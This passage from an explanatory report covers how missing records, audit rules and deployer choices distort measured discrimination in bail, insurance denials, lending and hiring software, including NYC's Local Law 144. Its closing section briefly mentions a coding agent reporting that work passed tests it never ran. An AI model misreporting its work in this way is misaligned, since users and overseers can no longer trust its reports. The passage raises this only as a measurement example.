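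Judges who decide on bail create the same gap. A released defendant may miss a court date or be arrested again, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have done so. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), the economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull estimated the missing part from differences between judges in New York City. Which judge hears a case there is close to random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose three judges handle defendants of one race as follows:

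| Judge | Defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 16% |
| Moderate | 80% | 19% |
| Lenient | 90% | 22% |

Each increase of ten percentage points in the release rate adds three percentage points to the misconduct rate. If that trend continues, a judge who released everyone would see misconduct in 25% of cases, which is the risk for the whole group, including the people in jail.

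With that number, the economists can work out how often a judge releases defendants who would have behaved well. Of every 100 defendants, the moderate judge releases 80, and about 65 of them behave well. Since 75 of the 100 would have behaved well if released, the judge releases about 86% of that group. Repeating the calculation for defendants of another race shows whether those who would behave well have the same chance of release. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull also made the comparison for defendants who would have misbehaved. They concluded that about two-thirds of the gap between white and Black release rates came from unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct.

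A companion paper, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), applied the method to a machine learning model that did not use race. The model recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

The line is least reliable between 90% and 100%, where there are no data. Unless we assume a shape for that stretch, the lenient judge's records show only that the group's risk is between about 20% and 30%. That range is narrow enough to be useful because New York judges release most defendants. An employer whose most generous recruiter advances 20% of applicants would have to extend the line across the other 80%, and the result would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape. The problem is worse for a single screening program with one cutoff, because it provides no variation in leniency from which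 to estimate a line.

### Denials that nobody appeals

Appeals can supply some of the missing outcomes, since someone else reviews the decision. But the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people a system turned down.

Members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans paid for largely by the US government, sued the insurer over its use of a program called nH Predict. The program, made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital by comparing the patient with six million others in a database. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors' judgment to cut off care. It also alleges that the program has a "90% error rate" and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

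Neither figure measures nH Predict. The plaintiffs allege "upon information and belief" that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, so they have not yet offered proof. They take the 0.2% from a study by the health research organization KFF, which covered plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021. Those plans mostly serve people too young for Medicare.

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations and argues that the reversal figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. The company also told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage.

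Even if both figures were right, they would not establish an error rate. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal 200 of them, and reviewers, who are always right, reverse 180. The share of denials that were wrongful could be anywhere from 0.18% (the 180 reversals alone) to 99.98% (those 180 plus all 99,800 denials that nobody appealed).

More appeals would only slowly narrow the possible range for the share of denials that were wrongful. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023 for prior authorization, the advance approval that insurers require for some treatments. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. If exactly 80% succeeded, the share of wrongful denials could still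 be anywhere from 9.6% to 97.6%, because the other 88% of denials were not appealed.

The direction of the bias is also uncertain. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate across all denials. But very sick patients may be wrongly denied most often and be least able to appeal. A denial can also be reversed without a finding of error. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth usually doesn't contest appeals that reach a judge, and a reviewer may see medical records that the insurer lacked.

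The plaintiffs' own appeals had mixed results. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, appealed repeatedly and lost. Glennette Kell won her first appeal, but the company issued another denial and she lost the next one. These cases don't refute the 90% figure, because people who win their appeals have less reason to sue.

UnitedHealth's denial rate is evidence in the case that does not depend on who appealed. A 2024 Senate staff report found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cites the report in its *Order* (2026) on which documents UnitedHealth must hand over. The increase is a good reason to investigate the program, although other policies may have changed at the same time.

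The court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents dating back to 2017, which should help distinguish between these explanations. The documents include records of how the program works and how an internal AI board reviewed it, but not its source code or data.

The court dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims but let two contract claims proceed. These concern whether UnitedHealth broke its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the plaintiffs could win without proving any error rate. The court has not certified a class. In May, the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request certification and set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027. Those dates may have moved, because in September the District Court (2026) extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and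 asked both sides to propose other changes to the schedule.

### Learning from users' reports

Researchers have begun to ask what systematically collected complaints could show. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, an extended abstract from a 2025 machine learning workshop, describes a central system to which users of a deployed AI product would submit reports. The organizers would have to reward people for useful reports and draw conclusions from a self-selected sample.

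A count of reports is a poor measure of how common a problem is, but it may show which groups the problem affects most. Suppose people over 60 make up 20% of a chatbot's users and file 40% of the reports of harmful advice. They file reports at about 2.7 times the rate of younger users. If both groups report the same share of the harm they experience, older users also experience harm about 2.7 times as often. The same gap would appear if both groups experienced harm equally often but older users were about 2.7 times as likely to report it.

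*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) sets out what an analyst must assume about reporting to draw such conclusions, and combines those assumptions with a sequential test. On data about mortgages and vaccine side effects, the method identified groups that researchers already knew were worse affected, using only a fraction of the original data. This suggests that reports can work as an early warning, but the assumptions may not hold for a chatbot, because its users may not realize that its advice was harmful.

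### Race inferred from names and addresses

Even complete records of decisions and outcomes cannot reveal a gap between groups if they don't show which group each person belongs to. Chien and colleagues say researchers could help investigators solve this problem too. Published audits may also leave out whole categories of people.

Lenders usually fill this gap with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial makeup of people with the applicant's surname, taken from the census, then adjusts it for where the applicant lives. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white. The applicant's neighborhood is home to 4 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 white Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.5 × 4) ÷ (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 80%.

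An analyst can set a threshold for these probabilities, such as 80%, assign people any race whose probability reaches it, and drop everyone else. Alternatively, the analyst can weight people by their probabilities, so that this applicant counts as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one.

Either method can distort the gap. For example, three neighborhoods might each have 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 90%, 50% and 10% are Black and the rest white. The analyst knows where applicants live but not their race. Lender A ignores race and approves 50% of applicants from the first neighborhood, 65% from the second and 80% from the third. Lender B approves 50% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, whatever their neighborhood.

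| | True gap in approval rates | Gap using an 80% threshold | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 16 points | 30 points | 16 points |
| Lender B | 30 points | 24 points | 13 points |

The threshold nearly doubles the measured gap for Lender A, because it drops the mixed neighborhood and compares the two extremes. Both methods shrink the measured gap for Lender B, because they count some white applicants as Black and some Black applicants as white. Lender B openly favors white applicants and has the larger true gap, but its measured gap is smaller than Lender A's under either method.

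Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) explain these errors in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. They tested both methods on public mortgage data, which include applicants' race, so the true gap was known. Thresholds generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold, while weights tended to understate it. If an analyst reports only one of these estimates, the choice of method may therefore determine whether the reported gap is too large or too small.

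### People who never apply

Selection rates count only applicants, so they can hide whatever kept other people from applying. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women would want a job, but the employer's advertising reaches mostly men, so 800 men and 200 women apply. The employer hires 10% of each group. The impact ratio is 1.00, but 8% of the interested men got jobs, compared with 2% of the interested women.

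Recruitment can also make a fair employer look worse. If half of 800 male applicants and half of 200 female applicants are qualified, a perfect screener passes 50% of each group. If a recruiting drive then attracts 300 more women, of whom 60 are qualified, the screener passes 160 of 500 women, or 32%. The impact ratio falls to 0.64 even though more women pass. The Uniform Guidelines include exceptions for discouraged applicants and special recruiting drives to address situations like these.

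Software can affect who applies for a job. Chien and colleagues describe a complaint in which the group Real Women in Trucking alleges that Meta's ad delivery system targeted job applicants by gender and age. A woman who didn't apply for a trucking job because she never saw the ad would not appear in the company's hiring data.

The Supreme Court recognized this problem in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977). It held that people deterred from applying by an employer's discrimination could win relief if they proved they would otherwise have applied. To find such cases, investigators have to look beyond applicants and compare the employer's workforce with those of other employers or with the local population.

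In the United States, the main source for that comparison is a form called the EEO-1. Each year, private employers with at least 100 workers and federal contractors with at least 50 must report how many people of each sex and race they employ in each of ten job categories. According to Olson and Savage, the reports typically cover 73,000 employers and more than 50 million workers.

On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1 and similar reports from unions, schools and state and local governments. The EEOC (2026) estimates that the reports cost employers almost $275 million a year and the agency itself almost $4 million. It objects that employers must report even when nobody has accused them of anything, and points out that it could still request records while investigating a charge. It also warns that the reports may encourage discrimination by employers who wrongly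 believe they may use race or sex "to correct statistical imbalances" (quoted in Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

A group of former Democratic EEOC commissioners and legal counselors replied that there is little evidence of companies using the data for quotas. They said tracking the data encourages employers to look for unnecessary barriers. Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted no, said the agency had used the reports to check whether one worker's complaint was part of a wider pattern. She cited Vallarta, a California supermarket chain that the EEOC is investigating for allegedly refusing to recruit, hire or promote people who are not Hispanic. Its EEO-1 data showed nearly all of its employees were Hispanic.

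The EEOC's argument that it can rely on individual charges is weakest for people who never applied, because they seldom know they have anything to complain about. Without the annual reports, the agency would also find it harder to tell whether a workforce under investigation was unusual for its industry. But the reports use ten very broad categories and count employees rather than applicants, so they cannot show whether a lopsided workforce came from a résumé screener, the company's advertising or the choices of local workers.

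The public comment period ended in August with nearly 3,000 comments, according to Law360's *EEOC Plan To End Data Surveys Draws About 3K Comments*. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule since. DirectEmployers (2026) advises federal contractors that their filing obligations continue until the EEOC issues one, and that the Uniform Guidelines' separate recordkeeping rules are unaffected. But the collection has already stalled. Greene reports that the agency did not announce the start of the 2026 cycle in May, and Olson and Savage report that it has not published the data it collected for 2024.

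### Which gaps better records would close

Missing data on group membership is the easiest gap to close, because an organization can ask people. Employers can keep the answers away from recruiters and screening software. Some people will decline to answer, but an analyst can count them. Lenders have fewer options, because US rules generally bar them from asking about race for loans other than mortgages.

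An insurer could record each denial with the software's recommendation, then have independent doctors review a random sample. If they reviewed 200 of the 100,000 denials in the earlier example and judged 180 to be wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 85% to 94%. These counts are the same as in the appeals example, but because the sample is random, they can be used to estimate the error rate for all 100,000 denials.

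Records can only partly show who was deterred from applying. An advertising platform can log who saw a job ad, and an employer can count people who abandoned its application form. Neither record would show that someone didn't apply because they had heard the company didn't hire people over 50.

An organization can't find out how rejected people would have done without accepting some of them. A lender might approve 200 randomly chosen applicants whom its model had rejected. If 30 defaulted, the default rate among all the rejected applicants would probably be between 10% and 20%. The lender would lose money on some of those loans, and a bad hire would cost an employer more than a bad loan costs a lender. Hospitals and courts could not ethically withhold care or jail people at random. They could sometimes learn from differences between decision-makers instead, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did.

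## How deployers shape the numbers they report

A deployer with complete records still decides which of them to count, which statistic to publish and sometimes whether to publish anything. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to publish statistics on their automated hiring tools but leaves many of these decisions to the employers.

### What a New York audit measures

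New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening people for jobs or promotions with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results online and notify applicants who live in the city. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

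If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for every combination of the two, so a full audit contains 23 ratios. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses each group's "scoring rate," the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample.

The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a low ratio can publish the result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws still apply. It also doesn't require auditors to examine age or disability.

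### Whether the law applies, and whose data count

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring software. One gives the score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and a work sample. The other weights all three equally. Only the first employer needs an audit. The lawyer Reid Skibell told Law360 that employers can "sort of unilaterally opt out" by concluding that they aren't covered.

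An employer that accepts it needs an audit has some choice about whose decisions go into it. Auditors normally use records from the tool's real use, but they may pool records from several employers, even ones hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some data, however little, or has never used the tool. Pooling can hide a gap that exists at every employer, as in the earlier example of a vendor with two clients. Employers may also limit the data to one region or period, though the city says the audit should explain why.

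Auditors can use artificial test data if there are too few real records for a "statistically significant bias audit," a phrase the city has not defined. The phrase is confusing because significance describes a gap, not an amount of data. A fair tool may show no significant gap even after a million applicants. The drafters probably meant that the audit should have enough statistical power, but the auditor decides how much is enough. The city has also set no standards for the test data.

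In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, 116 in total, published in 44 reports. About three-quarters of the reports used real records, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make the source clear. One auditor had created applicants' scores with a random number generator. Those scores would be similar on average across groups whatever the tool did, so the results could not show how the tool treats applicants.

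The researchers usually could not tell how much of the data in a pooled audit came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to contain results from the same analyses. The rules allow employers to share an audit, so this is not necessarily a violation. But an applicant who reads JetBlue's report may learn little about how JetBlue uses the tool.

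### Small groups and unknown applicants

The rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the auditor must still explain the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate. In the city's example of an audit, a tool assessed more than 2,500 applicants, and only one impact ratio fell below 0.80. That ratio was for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. An auditor could leave it out and publish a table in which every remaining impact ratio satisfies the four-fifths rule.

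Auditors have a good statistical reason to leave out a small group, because a single selection can change its ratio a lot. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 women, their ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90. But if auditors always leave the group out, nobody will notice when the same pattern appears in audit after audit. Combining the group's results across employers, with each employer as a separate stratum, would be more informative than omitting them.

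Applicants whose race or sex is unknown are a bigger problem. Lenders infer these traits from surnames and addresses, but the city does not let auditors do so. The auditor instead leaves these applicants out of the calculations and reports how many there were. In the city's example, 250 applicants are left out. Among the rest, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate was 0.84. The table shows how including the 250 applicants could change this ratio, assuming that the white selection rate stays the same.

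| Assumption about the 250 unknown applicants | Black selection rate | Ratio to the white rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rules require | 44% | 0.84 |
| 38 are Black, and the tool rejected them all | 40% | 0.77 |
| 38 are Black, and the tool selected them all | 49% | 0.94 |
| All are Black, and the tool rejected them all | 27% | 0.51 |
| All are Black, and the tool selected them all | 66% | 1.27 |

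The figure of 38 is based on the assumption that Black people make up the same share of the unknown applicants as of the known ones. Even under that assumption, the missing data could change whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and in several audits the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. The researchers calculated how low each published ratio could go. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them, which they acknowledge is unlikely. If the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure was 28%, including ratios that were already below 0.80 as published.

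Data can be missing innocently, because applicants may decline to answer, but an employer could also deliberately make the questions easy to skip. In both cases, the auditor could narrow the range of possible results by reporting how many of the applicants with missing data the tool selected, though the law does not require this.

### Scores judged against the median

For tools that give scores, the city set the cutoff at the median, so the comparison shows how each group would fare if the employer advanced half of all applicants. Most employers advance a smaller share, and two groups with equal shares above the median can have very different shares near the top.

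Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves with an average of 0. The standard deviation is 1 for group A and 0.8 for group B, so group B has fewer extreme scores. This can happen if the tool has less useful information about group B.

| Cutoff score | Group A above it | Group B above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 0.86 |
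| 1.0 | 16% | 11% | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 3.0% | 0.45 |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.27 |

If an employer interviewed the top 5% of applicants, the cutoff would be about 1.5. Group B's members would get interviews at less than half of group A's rate, but the published audit would show a ratio of 1.00. The auditor would have followed the rules exactly, and the employer need not have hidden anything.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked for Holistic AI, a company that conducts these audits, warned about this problem in *Local Law 144* before the city adopted the rule. They had scores from ten models that a recruitment company had used on 77,460 candidates, and they knew the company's real cutoff was 50 out of 100. They compared the impact ratios at the median and at 50, by sex and by ethnicity, for a total of 20 comparisons.

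In four of the 20, the median and the real cutoff gave different results under the four-fifths rule, either overall or for a particular group. The median missed a problem in three of the four. For one model, candidates of two or more races had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the real cutoff. Another of the three differences was trivial (0.80 against 0.79). In the fourth case, the median made the model look worse. So the median usually did not hide gaps in these data. But the cutoff of 50 was fairly close to the median, and the bell-curve example suggests that the disagreement would be larger for a more selective employer.

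The researchers proposed averaging the impact ratio over all possible cutoffs, or reporting the share of cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.80. They thought it was better to test the employer's actual cutoff if it is fixed. This is difficult in a pooled audit because each employer may set its own cutoff.

### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

Few employers published anything at first. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

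Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers needed an audit, so we can't conclude that 95% of them were breaking the law. If only 20 needed one, 90% of those complied, and if 200 did, only 9% complied. The researchers call this "null compliance," meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the others are violating the law.

An employer without a visible audit may not use an automated tool, or may consider its tool outside the law's scope. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit on an obscure page. Some employers stopped using these tools because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), so a missing audit can also mean that the law changed an employer's behavior.

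An employer may also have carried out an audit and withheld it because the result was bad. Wright and colleagues calculate that a year of daily fines would cost at most $547,500, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Publishing a low impact ratio gives plaintiffs evidence they would otherwise struggle to obtain. Employers with bad results therefore have a financial reason to risk the fine that employers with good results lack.

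If employers act on that incentive, the published audits will make the tools in use look better than they are. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues found, 96% were above 0.80. Most tools may satisfy the four-fifths rule, or employers may have withheld the worst audits. Employers did not withhold every unflattering result, since 53% of the audits in a later collection by Gerchick and colleagues contained at least one ratio below 0.80. That figure is compatible with the earlier 96%. If each audit had 23 ratios and 4% of all ratios were below 0.80, scattered at random, more than half of the audits would contain at least one low ratio.

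### The comptroller's review

Only a government agency could find out which employers are using tools without an audit. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law during the law's first two years. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

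The possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. None was a finding that a tool discriminated. Bre Timko and Dave Schmidt describe these possible violations in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. They also explain that the 32 companies came from a list of companies that had published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Neither review therefore shows how many companies had failed to publish one.

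The department mostly waited for complaints and received few. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. In one case, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints was therefore almost no evidence that employers were complying. Applicants also had little chance of knowing they had grounds to complain, because an employer that ignored the law would not have told them about its tool.

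The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violators nobody had complained about, the two steps that would have done the most to show what a missing audit means.

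The comptroller's staff described enforcement actions as rare. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), published in August, still calls enforcement "quiet" and mentions no case that the city has brought since the comptroller's report. In *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the city ordered a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city also depends on self-reporting for its own software, relying on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use.

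Other states have not copied the audit requirement. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not they publish anything. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to notify applicants about automated tools. Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test their tools, but also to look for a test that their tools will pass.

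### Searching for a model that looks fair

A deployer can publish an accurate test result that its model will not match in use. Suppose each model that a vendor trains would select 40% of men and 28% of women in the long run, an impact ratio of 0.70. On a test sample of 500 men and 500 women, each model has about a 7% chance of scoring at least 0.80 by luck. If the vendor trains 20 models and tests each on a different random sample, the chance that at least one scores that high is about 75%. The vendor can then sell that model and truthfully report its test result.

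*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses the term "discrimination-hacking," or d-hacking, for testing many models and reporting the one that looks least discriminatory. The name comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher analyzes the same data in many ways until something looks statistically significant. D-hacking can be accidental, for example when a lender searches in good faith for a less discriminatory model. Such a search is useful, but it is a mistake to assume that the chosen model will do as well in use as it did in the test used to choose it.

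The researchers used mortgage records from Boston to demonstrate the problem. They trained four common types of model to approve men and women at equal rates, then measured the gap that remained. They repeated this ten times, each time randomly splitting the records into training and test sets. The last column of the table shows the test most favorable to logistic regression, one of the simplest types.

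| Model type | Average gap over ten tests | Gap in the test that flattered logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression had by far the largest average gap, but a company that published only the test most favorable to it could present it as the fairest of the four. In a set of German credit records, logistic regression again had the largest average gap, at 9.2 points, but in its best test the gap was only 0.8 points, much smaller than any other model's in that test.

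A model can also become less fair when applied to a different population. In a second experiment, the researchers trained and tested models in Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression grew from 8.7 points to 30.6. Random forest had the smallest gap in the county, but its gap grew from 1.0 point to 5.9 in the rural area, where the support vector machine had a smaller one. The fairest model also changed when the researchers trained models on Californians' incomes and applied them in Tennessee. The gap grew for all eight models across the two comparisons.

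These are small demonstrations that the researchers chose to illustrate a danger, so they don't show how often it occurs in commercial systems. The pymetrics study is some evidence that models can stay fair in deployment, since those screened for disparities in testing still had good average ratios with real candidates. But the ratios for Black candidates may have fallen below 0.80 in several of those models, as one would expect if some had passed the test by luck.

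### Choosing the statistic

Deployers can also choose among statistics after seeing the results. In the COMPAS dispute, the same records supported both a claim of bias, based on error rates, and a defense, based on how often defendants with the same score reoffended. London's police emphasize false alerts as a share of faces scanned, which gives a much smaller number than the share of alerts that are false. Each figure is correct, so checking the arithmetic will not reveal that someone picked the most favorable one.

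Even a measure as simple as the impact ratio depends on which group the auditor uses for comparison. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit." The scoring rate is 64% for Hispanic applicants, 50% for Black applicants and 37.5% for white applicants. Black applicants' ratio is 0.78 if the auditor compares them with the highest-scoring group, as the rules require, but 1.33 if the comparison is with white applicants.

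Under the city's formula, no ratio should exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one higher ratio in 54% of the audits, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. An auditor might sensibly avoid the highest-scoring group because it is small. The example includes only 28 Hispanic applicants, and a larger group would give a steadier comparison. But whatever the auditor's reason, choosing a group with a lower rate raises every other group's ratio.

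### Showing the auditor a selected sample

A deployer that controls the records can mislead an auditor without altering any of them. Suppose an employer's software selected 400 of 1,000 men and 280 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's was 0.70. If the employer gives the auditor the records of only 500 men and 500 women, including 200 selected people from each group, the ratio in the sample is 1.00.

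Comparing the sample with what is known about all the applicants, such as their ages and education, may not reveal that the sample is biased. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2020), Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara designed a method for choosing a sample that looks fair but otherwise closely resembles the full data, and they found that the deception was hard to detect. The auditor in the example would have caught it by getting the total number of women selected from a source that the employer did not control.

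An employer could produce the same distortion by accident. It may send only last year's records because the older ones are in a different system, or leave out a region that uses another vendor. AI companies similarly choose which conversations to include in a published rate of chatbot misbehavior.

An auditor can usually correct a distortion without knowing whether it was deliberate. Testing the tool on a fresh random sample exposes a lucky model and a dishonestly chosen one equally well. Intent matters more for deciding on a penalty, and the best evidence of it is a record of the work. A company that tried 20 models and disclosed all 20 results lets readers judge how much luck was involved, but if it kept only the best result, it may have been dishonest or may just have kept poor records.

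### Fixing the test in advance

Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that developers commit to their fairness tests before running them and document every analysis. This would make it harder to pick a favorable statistic or hide failed attempts. They argue that courts have long required plaintiffs to show that a disparity did not result from chance or a particular choice of measurement, and that a company claiming its model is fair should meet a similar standard.

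The main weakness of fixing the statistic in advance is that it may not match how an employer uses the tool. For scoring tools, New York City requires every employer to publish impact ratios calculated at the median score, which may not be the employer's own cutoff. A better rule would make each employer declare its cutoff before the audit and report the impact ratio at that cutoff. Employers could still change the cutoff afterwards, so the auditor would also need to report ratios at several others.

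Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and the agency to keep every audit in a public archive. Some employers replace last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the old figures disappear. An archive would preserve them. It would not reveal employers that wrongly decided the law did not apply to them, unless the agency also made employers register the tools they considered exempt.

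### Letting auditors choose the data

The most direct protection against a selected sample is to have the auditor draw the sample. The auditor needs a complete list of the tool's decisions, including rejections, because a random sample from an incomplete list will have the same gaps. If a vendor's servers and an employer's hiring system both log applications, the auditor can compare the two logs to look for missing records.

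Local Law 144 gives auditors no right to any of this. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules don't specify how auditors get access to a tool, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it. Auditors have told researchers that they struggled to get the data they thought they needed. Access to the software would also let them run tests such as name swaps. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that companies could provide this access remotely, so that auditors could run any test without being able to copy the model.

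Better access would not make auditors independent. The rules bar an auditor from having a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but employers and vendors hire the auditors, who don't need the city's approval. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' collection judged whether tools had "passed" various standards, even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool. The auditor's clients may all have had good tools, or those with bad results may not have published their audits.

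### Meta's housing ads

A government can also require independent checking as part of a settlement. In June 2022, the US Justice Department settled a case against Meta that alleged Facebook's system for delivering housing ads discriminated by race, ethnicity and sex. Chien and colleagues report that Meta had to stop using protected characteristics to target these ads and develop a system that did not discriminate. Meta also paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act. The settlement called for an independent reviewer to verify that the new system met standards agreed with the government.

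This arrangement was much stronger than Local Law 144 because the government required Meta to change its system as well as report on it, and Meta could not simply declare that it had complied. People who never see an ad cannot complain about it, and only Meta had full records of who saw which ads.

But a reviewer can only verify the measure that the parties have agreed on. If an ad reached men and women in the right proportions but reached one group only after the best apartments had gone, a check of the proportions would not detect the delay. The arrangement also depended on a federal lawsuit. Now that the Justice Department has turned against disparate impact liability, similar federal settlements based on unequal outcomes seem unlikely soon.

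### What outsiders can prove with little data

Plaintiffs usually have less access than auditors, yet they may have to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik et al., 2025) describes why this is hard when the software is a large AI model. Plaintiffs would need to train an alternative model of similar quality, but they lack the computing power and the data. If they ask for the training data or the model itself, the company can argue that these are trade secrets.

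The researchers propose proving, without building a better model, that one could exist. Each possible model can be plotted on a graph, with its prediction error on the vertical axis and the gap in its selection rates on the horizontal axis. The lowest achievable error for each gap forms a curve called the Pareto frontier. A model on the curve cannot become fairer without becoming less accurate. If the company's model is well above the curve, a fairer model of equal accuracy should be possible.

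Finding the curve directly would mean training many large models. The researchers instead derived a formula for how the curve shifts as models get larger and are trained on more data. The plaintiffs can train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to them, and estimate the curve for a model as large as the company's.

So far, the researchers have tested this only on synthetic data, for one measure of error and one measure of fairness. A court that required an "equally effective" alternative might also want to see the alternative model itself rather than an estimate that one exists. The plaintiffs would still need the company to disclose the size of its model, the amount of training data and a small sample of those data. If the company chose the sample, the plaintiffs would be in the same position as the auditor who received 1,000 carefully selected records. A judge could prevent that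 by ordering the company to let a neutral expert draw the sample at random.

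## What measured rates show about chatbots and coding agents

An auditor of hiring software can compare women's selection rate with men's, but many kinds of misbehavior have no such comparison group. For example, a chatbot may invent a fact, or a coding agent, which writes and runs software on a user's behalf, may report that its work passed tests it never ran. If 0.3% of a chatbot's replies contain an invented fact, someone has to choose a standard before that rate can be judged good or bad.

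A model's rate of misbehavior is easiest to compare with an earlier model's, because the developer already has those records, but the rate can fall and still be too high. A comparison with humans doing the same work may be more relevant, but then someone has to count the humans' errors too, as in road safety statistics for drivers. A regulator can also set a fixed limit, such as the 1 in 1,000 that UK police guidance allows for false face matches.

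A measured rate also depends on the unit being counted. If each reply has a 0.3% chance of containing an invented fact and the errors are independent, a conversation with ten replies has about a 3% chance of containing at least one, and a developer could truthfully publish either figure.

### How a judge turns conversations into a rate

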